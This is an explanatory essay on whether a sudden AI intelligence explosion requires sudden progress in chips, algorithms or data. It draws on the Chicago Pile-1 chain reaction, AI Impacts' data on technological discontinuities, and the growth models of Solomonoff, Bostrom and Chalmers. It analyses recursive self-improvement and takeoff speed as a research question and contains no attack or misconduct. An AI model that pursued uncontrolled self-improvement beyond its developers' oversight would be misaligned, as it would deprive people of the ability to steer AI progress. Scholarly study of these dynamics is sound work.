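# Whether a sudden intelligence explosion needs sudden progress in the technologies beneath it

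## What counts as a jump, and what counts as an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that machines far surpass human ability. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

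For decades, the intelligence explosion was a thought experiment. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They think further automating research and development (R&D) might soon set off an explosion.

A sudden intelligence explosion may not need a breakthrough, such as a radically new chip or the discovery of a single secret of intelligence. Chips, algorithms and data might keep improving at roughly their usual pace while machine intelligence rises sharply within months. Whether that could happen depends on facts about AI research, many of them still unknown. It also depends on what "sudden", "explosion" and "underlying technologies" mean, and writers on the subject use these terms quite differently.

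### The technologies underneath

Chan and colleagues divide the sources of AI progress into hardware and software. Hardware progress means more and better computing chips. Software progress covers the data a system learns from, the algorithms it uses to learn and run, the code, and the research methods a laboratory uses to find improvements. Software can improve much faster because a company can put a better AI system to work on its successor almost at once, while producing better chips usually means waiting years for factories.

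In most of the scenarios that researchers discuss, AI systems bring about the intelligence explosion by improving algorithms, so the algorithms advance very quickly. If algorithms count among the underlying technologies, the explosion needs sudden progress beneath it by definition. The question is interesting only if it concerns what enters the process from outside, such as the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the pace of discovery before AI takes over the work. Could AI ability surge while all of these increase slowly, or not at all?

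That depends heavily on how well one input can replace another. If a removal firm has ten vans and two drivers, it can run only two vans at a time, and an eleventh van changes nothing. Economists call such inputs complements. Neither can replace the other, so the scarcer one limits the result. AI research may have several inputs of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers human labour, data and the computing power that laboratories use for training and experiments. If AI systems can write any program but have poor taste in research problems, for example, then the number of people with good taste limits progress, and adding more AI systems doesn't help.

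Complements can produce a surge, although they usually come up as a reason to expect slow progress. When the removal firm hires eight more drivers, its output rises fivefold overnight with the same number of vans.

### Four things that people call sudden

In mathematics, a quantity jumps if it changes from one value to another without passing through the values in between. Software does this constantly. When a company releases a new AI model that beats its rivals, the quality of the best model on the market jumps, even if the improvement is small. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the feedback in AI development to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound takes time to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. At a distance of thirty metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, and listeners often do not notice the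 steps. Because a jump in this strict sense can be any size, the definition does little to distinguish a dramatic change from a trivial one.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) measures a technological jump, or discontinuity, by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If an engine's efficiency has risen by one point a year for decades and a new design adds twelve points at once, that is a discontinuity of twelve years. AI Impacts, a research group, regards jumps of more than about ten years as rare. It excludes measures that start from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in that brand of scooter. The method also requires some judgement about which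 trend to extend, and when progress was already accelerating, this choice can determine whether an advance counts as a discontinuity.

Progress can also be extremely fast without any break in the trend. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could happen either way. In a discontinuous takeoff, AI enters a new mode of growth, with a sudden step up in its ability or in the rate at which its ability grows, perhaps because it has gained a last missing component. In a fast but continuous takeoff, growth is very steep but follows the same pattern throughout. Either could be over in months, and they differ mostly in the years before. The acceleration in a continuous takeoff is visible well in advance, because AI systems that speed up research slightly come first, followed by systems that speed it up a good deal and then by systems that speed it up enormously.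 The years before a discontinuous takeoff may look quite ordinary. AI Impacts classes the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion as continuous, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but grants that it could look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

Finally, some changes look sudden only because observers did not see them coming. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year, in a world that can measure this only vaguely. The rate is the same throughout, but the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes the whole of society.

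A related argument starts from the claim that human abilities span a narrow range. A diagram in the essay *My Childhood Role Model* places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together at the left of a line that runs on far to the right. If the human range is that narrow, an AI that improves steadily could cross it before anyone notices that the machine is nearly human. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* sets out this inference and then rejects it, so the narrowness of the human range is a disputed premise. The IQ example does not need that premise, because poor measurement is enough for steady progress in the underlying technologies to produce a result that is "sudden" in this weak sense.

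Better measurement would remove some of the surprise, and two measures are often used. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives it for a success rate of 80%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmark tests into one score per model. Neither measures intelligence directly. METR (2026) puts the historical error in its time horizons at a factor of about two in each direction, with larger errors for recent models. It also finds horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software tasks, so a jump on one kind of task may barely show on another.

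### Steady growth and quickening growth

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A quantity that keeps doubling in equal times grows exponentially, but exponential growth can be fast or slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years would take twenty years.

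In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares a quantity that doubles every 12 months with one whose doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, each three quarters as long as the last.

| Level, compared with the start | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: total time | Super-exponential: length of this doubling | Super-exponential: total time |
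|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 24 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 36 months | 6.75 months | 27.75 months |

The difference is still modest after ten doublings, when both quantities are about a thousand times their starting level. The exponential one has taken ten years to get there, and the super-exponential one less than four. The next ten doublings would take the exponential quantity another ten years and the super-exponential one about two and a half months.

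Whether progress counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend it is compared with. Someone who compares AI models every three months, and expects one doubling a year, would find ten years of progress in a single interval and call it a large discontinuity. The same progress would be on trend for someone who had noticed that the doubling times were shrinking.

The ratio of three quarters is close to an estimate from Chan and colleagues. They calculate from one set of estimates that, once AI systems do all of the research, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the three-quarters ratio held for ever, the doublings in the table would all fit into 48 months, because 12 + 9 + 6.75 and so on adds up to 48. The quantity would pass every finite level before then. This is singular growth, which Chan and colleagues say cannot happen in reality because some problems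 have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

Ord stresses that super-exponential growth need not be singular. Suppose the nth doubling takes 12/n months, so the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. These lengths shrink towards zero too, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no date by which the quantity passes every level. Yet it reaches every level from four times to about a billion times its starting value *sooner* than the singular sequence in the table does. We therefore can't infer much about how fast people's lives would change from whether growth is singular.

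### Three definitions of an intelligence explosion

In Good's passage, a machine surpasses every human and designs better machines, and human intelligence falls far behind. Apart from the word "explosion", nothing in the passage indicates how fast this happens, and a process that took a century would fit the description.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its speed, as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less. They do not mention infinity, and the process they describe could begin before any machine surpasses people at everything. They concede that nobody yet has a precise test for when an explosion has begun.

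Cunningham and colleagues use the term much more strictly, only for when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. Chan and colleagues regard this milder condition as necessary for an explosion from software alone.

Suppose AI systems take over AI research, deliver six years of progress in six months, and then stall because they lack chips. This counts as an intelligence explosion under the "years into months" definition, but the stall rules it out under the "infinity" definition. Under Good's account, the answer depends on how far the machines had surpassed human ability when they stalled.

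Whether an explosion needs sudden progress in the underlying technologies also depends on the definition. If an explosion means infinite capability, it will not happen in the physical world, whether those technologies improve steadily or in leaps. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity, and he treats a prediction of it as a sign that the model must stop fitting before that point. He also identifies a specific obstacle, the generation time, which is how long the feedback loop takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helped to build. Singular growth requires this time to shrink towards zero. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs alone can currently take three months or more. If the loop has any minimum length, even enormous gains per generation will not produce singular growth.

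If an explosion means years of advances made in months, whether it needs sudden progress in the underlying technologies is an open question that evidence can help answer. This definition is therefore more useful for deciding what to expect, though the mathematics of the strict definition helps show what drives the acceleration. Contrary to Good's "unquestionably", Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation of research does not guarantee an explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may stall the feedback loop.

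### Possible, or likely?

The first of two questions is whether steady inputs could ever yield a sudden intelligence explosion. One sound mechanism is enough to show that they could, however rarely it operates. If a series of physically possible steps can turn steady inputs into a sudden rise in ability, then a sudden explosion does not always need sudden progress in the technologies beneath it.

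The other question is whether such a thing is likely for AI, and identifying a mechanism only begins to answer it. The philosopher Thorstad argues that it is not enough for very rapid growth to be physically possible or consistent with current evidence. He gives the example of a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model described the past fairly well, but it failed because the forces behind the growth did not last.

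Thorstad argues against a very ambitious claim, that self-improving machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His conclusion does not automatically apply to an explosion in the sense of Chan and colleagues, which might amount to three years of progress in three months and then stop. But his demand for evidence still applies to anyone who forecasts even that smaller explosion. They need some reason to think that AI systems will add to research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, and keep doing so for long enough to matter.

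## Past technologies and the first nuclear reactor

Writers on AI takeoff often cite a physical case in which steady additions produced a sudden change. In late 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built Chicago Pile-1, the first artificial nuclear reactor, by stacking graphite and uranium in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. Each layer was about ten centimetres thick. The 56th layer was much like the 55th, but at around that point the pile became able to sustain a chain reaction.

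### The chain reaction

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some of them split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, while the rest escape from the pile or hit atoms that absorb them without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. A bigger pile has less surface area relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes and k is higher.

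Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously, which gives the pile a weak but constant source. Suppose the source adds one neutron per generation. The pile then contains that neutron, k descendants of the one before it, k² descendants of the one before that, and so on. If k is below 1, these terms shrink and add up to 1/(1−k). The neutron level therefore settles at 100 times the source when k is 0.99, and at 1,000 times when k is 0.999. If k is above 1, the terms grow and the sum has no limit, and the neutrons keep multiplying even without the source.

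By this formula, the pile's neutron level is extremely sensitive to k near the threshold. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the neutron level by a quarter, while raising k from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it tenfold.

Fermi's team did not want to cross the threshold by accident, so they left a strip of indium foil near the centre of the pile each night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. The table gives some of the readings from Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952).

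| Layers | Count per minute | Effective radius squared, divided by the count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

The counts rise more and more steeply, so they are hard to extrapolate. The ratio in the last column is easier, because it falls to zero at the point where the count would become infinite. Fermi put this point at about layer 56. A straight line through the ratios at layers 15 and 25 reaches zero near layer 48, and a line through those at layers 51 and 54 reaches it near layer 56. The experimenters could therefore predict the threshold some thirty layers in advance, and the early extrapolations were safe because they placed it too soon rather than too late.

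These readings were valuable because the calculations made before construction were fairly inaccurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Experiments on smaller piles had given values of k that were too low.

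With all the neutron absorbers out of the finished pile, k was about 1.0006, so each generation of neutrons was 0.06% larger than the last. Fermi found that the number of neutrons doubled only about once a minute. Neutron generations can follow each other so quickly that even this small increase per generation might have been dangerous.

The neutrons in Chicago Pile-1 doubled so slowly because a small share of them arrived late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out at the instant a nucleus splits, but a few delayed neutrons come from the fragments, typically some seconds later. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the margin of safety at about 0.65%. If k exceeds 1 by more than that, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Chicago Pile-1 used less than a tenth of this margin. Its prompt neutrons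 alone would have given a k of about 0.994, so the reaction depended on the delayed neutrons and could grow only as fast as they arrived. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a report from the Los Alamos laboratory, puts the doubling time of a reaction that runs on prompt neutrons alone at a small fraction of a second.

On 2 December 1942, the team slowly pulled the last neutron-absorbing cadmium strip out of the pile. The power rose to about half a watt before the automatic safety rods stopped the reaction. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives 4.5 minutes of critical operation, while *If Anyone Builds It* gives 28 minutes. Ten days later, the team ran the pile at 200 watts and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building. That was about 70,000 times the power at layer 54, three layers earlier, which was roughly 0.003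 watts by Fermi's formula for converting counts into power.

The uranium and graphite did not suddenly improve during those three layers, and the neutron level did not jump when k passed 1. Just below the threshold, the level rises slowly for a long time before it settles. Just above it, the level also rises slowly, and with a control rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, the growth takes hours to become noticeable. An observer could hardly tell the two cases apart in the first few minutes. Crossing the threshold abruptly changes where the level ends up if nobody intervenes.

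### How far the comparison with AI goes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, told the story of the pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He used it to argue that a process that repeats the same step over and over need not behave smoothly, since a pile with a k of 1.0006 behaves very differently from one with a k of 0.9994. He proposed asking what an AI's multiplication factor is, meaning how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average.

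The formula applies fairly well to AI. Suppose each improvement lets AI systems find k further improvements. While k is below 1, human researchers act as the outside source, and AI multiplies their output by 1/(1−k), or 2 times when k is 0.5 and 10 times when k is 0.9. Once k is above 1, the improvements continue without the humans. A company could raise k gradually, by automating one research task after another, and still get a sudden change in the outcome when k passed 1, even if nobody invented a new kind of chip or algorithm at that point.

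In a later debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, but only "one hour earlier". Earlier nuclear experiments had little effect on the world. Fermi's readings fit this description. The count rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, which was obvious to anyone with a detector, but the pile's few thousandths of a watt were useless as a source of power. If AI research resembles the pile, people who measure it closely will see the threshold approaching while most others notice nothing.

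Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. The same event repeats in the pile, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each discovery has to be new. If researchers make the easy discoveries first, k falls over time, and the chain reaction may die out by itself.

An even more important difference is that AI systems doing AI research would change their own k. At the low power of the first reactor experiments, k depended on how much graphite and uranium people had stacked up, and the number of neutrons had practically no effect on it. The AI systems' k would rise as they became better researchers and fall as the easy ideas ran out. With a constant k above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. An AI whose k kept rising could grow super-exponentially, while one whose k was falling might stall after a doubling or two. The physics of uranium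 does not show which is more likely.

The feedback loop also takes much longer in AI. Delayed neutrons gave Fermi minutes to react. The corresponding delay in AI is the generation time, which Ord considers crucial to how any intelligence explosion would unfold. With training runs that last months, people would have more time to respond than Fermi did, though they would have to notice the problem.

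It could be difficult to tell when AI is approaching the threshold. Fermi's team raised k in tiny steps and took readings every day. An AI company may release only a few major models a year, and a single release could take k from well below 1 to above it. In that case, nobody would see the steep rise that 1/(1−k) predicts just before the threshold. AI also has no agreed measure of k. A commenter on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* objected that Yudkowsky had offered no mathematical or physical model to quantify his prediction.

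*If Anyone Builds It* treats this ignorance as a reason for alarm. In its account, Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the reaction in advance, while AI developers understand their systems far less well. It adds that even nuclear physicists have had bad surprises. The Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy because the designers wrongly assumed that lithium-7 would not take part in the reaction. This is a good argument for caution but weak evidence that an intelligence explosion is near, because nobody can show that k is close to 1 without being able to measure it.

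### Jumps in 38 technological trends

The pile shows that steady inputs can have sudden results. The historical record indicates how often this happens in technology, and AI Impacts examined that record in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have progressed suddenly, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from other people. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. For each technology, they chose one or more measurable quantities, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical data on them.

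AI Impacts measured each jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had passed since the previous data point. It recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". The researchers also judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. If so, they called the jump "robust".

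A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 of the jumps were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. Eighteen of the trends had no jump of even ten years.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean more than 2,000 years ahead of its trend. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, increased the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic by about 350 years' worth of progress. A material discovered in 1987 raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity (carrying electricity without resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress. But AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the energy of particle accelerators, the capacity of telecommunications links or US deaths from syphilis after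 penicillin arrived. It found none in image recognition either, even from AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the current wave of AI, though it had only two years of earlier competition results for comparison.

Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in 16 trends that tracked features people wanted but that were not the whole purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. Six other trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and they contained only two jumps, neither of them large. A rich builder can order a record-breaking tower, but it is harder to order a product that is suddenly much better at everything its users need.

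### Nuclear weapons

AI Impacts' most famous example is the atomic bomb. AI Impacts estimates that the bomb put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. But much of the science behind it had advanced step by step. Ernest Rutherford showed in 1911 that atoms have nuclei, though about a decade before the first reactor he still dismissed controlled nuclear energy as "moonshine", according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in 1938 that uranium nuclei can split.

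Fermi's group then improved its materials in modest steps. For a pile of unlimited size, which loses no neutrons through its surface, it measured a k of 0.87 in 1941 and 0.918 at the next attempt. By late 1942, purer graphite and uranium had raised this to between 1.03 and 1.07, according to Smyth. An engineer looking only at these numbers would have seen steady progress and no sign of a 7,000-year leap.

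The leap was so large because a splitting nucleus releases millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction between a few atoms, and no type of explosive releases an amount in between. Makers of chemical explosives could not have gradually reached the power of an atomic bomb, so the first working device was far above the trend for chemical explosives.

Two of the inputs were not steady, however. The discovery of fission, which can fairly be called a breakthrough, opened a route that leading physicists had thought closed. The US government then spent heavily on a wartime programme to produce uranium and plutonium on an industrial scale. A threshold in the physics explains why a pile with k slightly above 1 behaves so differently from one with k slightly below 1, but not why a usable bomb followed the discovery of fission in under seven years. The pile is therefore a cleaner example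 than the bomb of steady inputs producing a sudden result.

Whether the atomic bomb was a leap depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive energy per dollar, though it describes the evidence as weak. Atomic bombs were revolutionary for an air force with a limited number of planes, but they may have been no better value than ordinary bombs for one with plenty of planes and a limited budget.

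### AI Impacts' case against a jump near AGI

AI Impacts calls the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low" on its page about AGI. It reviews the arguments that AGI will be an exception and finds none compelling, though it considers the matter open because many thinkers disagree. One argument starts from the rapid success of humans compared with other apes. The others are mostly about the nature of software and intelligence.

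AI Impacts argues that jumps in progress are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It is replying to the suggestion that intelligence may depend on one simple idea, and that whoever finds it would gain an enormous amount at once. To expect a jump here, we would need strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

AI Impacts concludes that copying an AGI can amplify a jump that has some other cause but can't create one. The argument for a jump is that a company that has built one AGI can quickly run a huge number of copies, but the same is true of every computer program. When a better audio player comes out, it spreads across millions of machines, where it replaces one that was slightly worse.

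AGI might also be the last step in replacing human workers. A machine can't take over a job until it has every skill the job requires, and by then it may be far better than people at most of those skills. AI Impacts answers that people can usually use a machine's strengths long before the machine can replace them. For example, drivers already let computers find the route, so self-driving cars will not bring a sudden improvement in navigation. AI Impacts admits that this answer does not work for every skill.

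The argument most relevant to an intelligence explosion is based on a feedback loop. AI Impacts points out that positive feedback loops are common but very few become fast and persistent enough to dominate events. It would take the argument more seriously given evidence from quantitative models that the loop would produce very fast growth, or a strong reason to expect this loop to be exceptional.

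The reply about copying assumes that a slightly worse product is only slightly less useful. That is true of audio players but not of reactors. A pile with a k of 0.99 is practically useless as a source of power, and a million copies of it would not help much. It is an empirical question whether AI systems that can't quite automate research are more like audio players or subcritical piles. So far they look more like audio players, since they already write most of the code at the companies that build them. But there could still be a threshold later, beyond which the remaining human work no longer limits the pace of research.

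### Are past technologies the right comparison?

About a third of AI Impacts' 38 trends had at least one large and robust jump, but many of these trends cover centuries. On average, a trend had 0.001 such jumps per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. The selection of trends seems to strengthen AI Impacts' case, because the researchers looked for technologies that had jumped and therefore regard this rate as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

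However, counting by data point instead of by year gives a higher rate. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If an AI benchmark gets five new records a year, the same rate per record would imply a 7% chance of such a jump each year. That is probably too high, because frequent records tend to be small steps. Still, it is 70 times the estimate from counting the same historical data by year. The base rate looks "extremely low" partly because it was calculated per year in fields where new records used to be rare.

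The size of a jump also depends heavily on which quantity is measured. In 1889, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure in existence at the time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* warns in a footnote that one can define any number of similar trends, so the number of events is more informative than the number of jumps.

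The shape of the trend may matter most for an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years' progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 when it extrapolated in the usual linear or exponential way, but none when it used a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself rises. The same change reduced the lead of the *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian ship, over the warship trend from roughly 400 years to 11. Accelerating AI progress could likewise not count as a discontinuity if it were measured against a hyperbolic trend.

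Ten years is also a very high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, ten years of progress multiplies it by more than 100,000. An intelligence explosion that delivered three years of progress in three months would be a discontinuity of less than three years. AI Impacts would not record it, so the rarity of ten-year jumps is not evidence against such an explosion.

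Changes in the pace of progress are a better historical parallel for a sudden speed-up in AI than single jumps such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Land speed records never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress on a single linear trend, yet soon after the first jet-propelled car, improvement sped up from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. After the invention of printing, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

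Human inventors did nearly all of the work behind the 38 trends, though, and none of the technologies did its own research. The trends are good evidence that human research seldom produces a huge leap in one step, which should lower confidence that a single discovery will turn ordinary AI into superhuman AI. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once AI takes over the research.

AI Impacts can still answer that most feedback loops die out, and it reasonably asks for a specific reason to expect otherwise. But a base rate for all feedback loops lumps together those with a k far below 1 and those with a k close to it. Fermi had to take measurements on his own pile to find out whether it would go critical, and could not have learned this by counting how often other feedback loops had run away.

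## Computers that design faster computers

A computer that designs better computers changes the conditions for the next design cycle, whereas the neutrons in Fermi's early experiments multiplied without changing the pile. Writers on the intelligence explosion have discussed this kind of feedback since the 1960s. In its simplest version, chips improve by the same proportion in every cycle, but faster chips make the next cycle shorter, so their speed passes every limit within four years.

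### From Good to Chalmers and Bostrom

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spells out the step that turns Good's argument into a repeating process. If people designed the first machine that surpasses them, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

This argument doesn't guarantee that the improvements stay large. If the first successor were 10% better than its designer, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, every machine would beat the one before, but none would be even 22% better than the original designer. The argument also leaves open how long each machine takes to design.

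Chalmers divides the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

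He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle emulate. The second premise holds only if people build the first AI by a method they can keep improving. Biological reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend it to produce ever more intelligent babies.

The third premise of Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, 73 generations give a thousandfold increase, but at two years per generation that takes almost 150 years. Chalmers therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the machines mainly become faster. Either could happen without the other, but they work especially well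 together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the size and speed of the improvements in one equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad presents it, the rate at which an AI's intelligence rises equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit.

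If an AI's optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps slowly. Bostrom assumed instead that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so a machine that is twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for each further unit of intelligence. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I², which produces singular growth. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18 months. These figures fit a case in which human designers keep contributing a fixed amount of effort, equal to the AI's own at the start.

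Bostrom based the idea of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. If computing capacity doubles every 18 months with constant design effort, each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit halves each time.

### Two years, one year, six months

Suppose a team of AI designers runs on the chips it designs, and each doubling of chip speed takes two years of work at the team's original speed. After the first doubling, the designers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months.

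| Chip generation | Time to design it | Total time | Speed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024 times |

Each cycle takes half the time remaining before the four-year mark, so all the cycles together take four years. The explosion comes entirely from the shrinking delay, since the gain per cycle never grows and the designers improve only in speed.

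Yudkowsky published this series in 1996. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete and stopped endorsing its argument from hardware trends, which had led him to predict a singularity by 2021. Chalmers adds the assumption that each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last. Infinitely many generations would still occur within four years, so both intelligence and speed would exceed every limit.

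The idea behind the series goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but the model in that essay is more careful. It describes a community of computer scientists that consists of people at first and then of more and more machines. The community's size is c, and x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start. There are two equations:

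dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff assumes that people spend money on machines at a constant rate, R, and that the machines join the research community. If R is 1 and prices stay the same, a year's budget buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. He also assumes that a community of constant size improves computing power per dollar, x, exponentially, and that a community twice the size does so twice as fast. He chose the constant of proportionality, A, so that the human community alone would double x every four years, roughly the historical rate.

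Together, the equations imply that c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes c take less than five times as long to become infinite.

Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He estimated that by about 2025 the hardware for ten thousand human-level machines would cost $100 million, and that people might spend $10 million a year on it. With that yearly budget held constant, his equations have the community doubling in a little over five years, growing tenfold just before year ten and a hundredfold just before year eleven. The equations eventually reach infinity, which he took as a sign that they break down, but he considered a hundredfold increase very likely. He compared the result to humanity receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and large computers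 in a single year.

This is a clear example of steady spending producing a sudden result, but it assumes that research keeps yielding gains at the same rate. Solomonoff acknowledged that computing had become cheaper so steadily only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. A smooth price trend may therefore depend on a series of breakthroughs. In his model, these breakthroughs need not become bigger or easier to find, but they must continue.

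### The growth law

A single equation covers slow growth, exponential growth and explosions:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the AI's ability, or the speed of its chips, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The constant k sets the pace and is unrelated to the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor. The growth exponent p determines how strongly A affects its own growth.

To find out how long A takes to rise from 1 to a given level, we can add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA/(kA^p). For any p except 1, these times add up to

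t = (1 − A^(1−p)) / (k(p − 1))

If p is above 1, A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows, so the total time never exceeds 1/(k(p−1)), which is the blow-up date. If p is below 1, A^(1−p) grows without limit, so the time to reach A does too, and there is no blow-up date. If p is exactly 1, the time is ln(A)/k, and A grows exponentially.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues estimate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to a p of about 1.4. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year in every case.

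| p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years | none |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years | none |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | none |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | half as long | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) calculated when the blow-up comes for exponents slightly above 1. If p is (n+1)/n and k is 1, it comes at time n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore means a wait of 100 time units, so growth can be singular and still be slow for a very long time.

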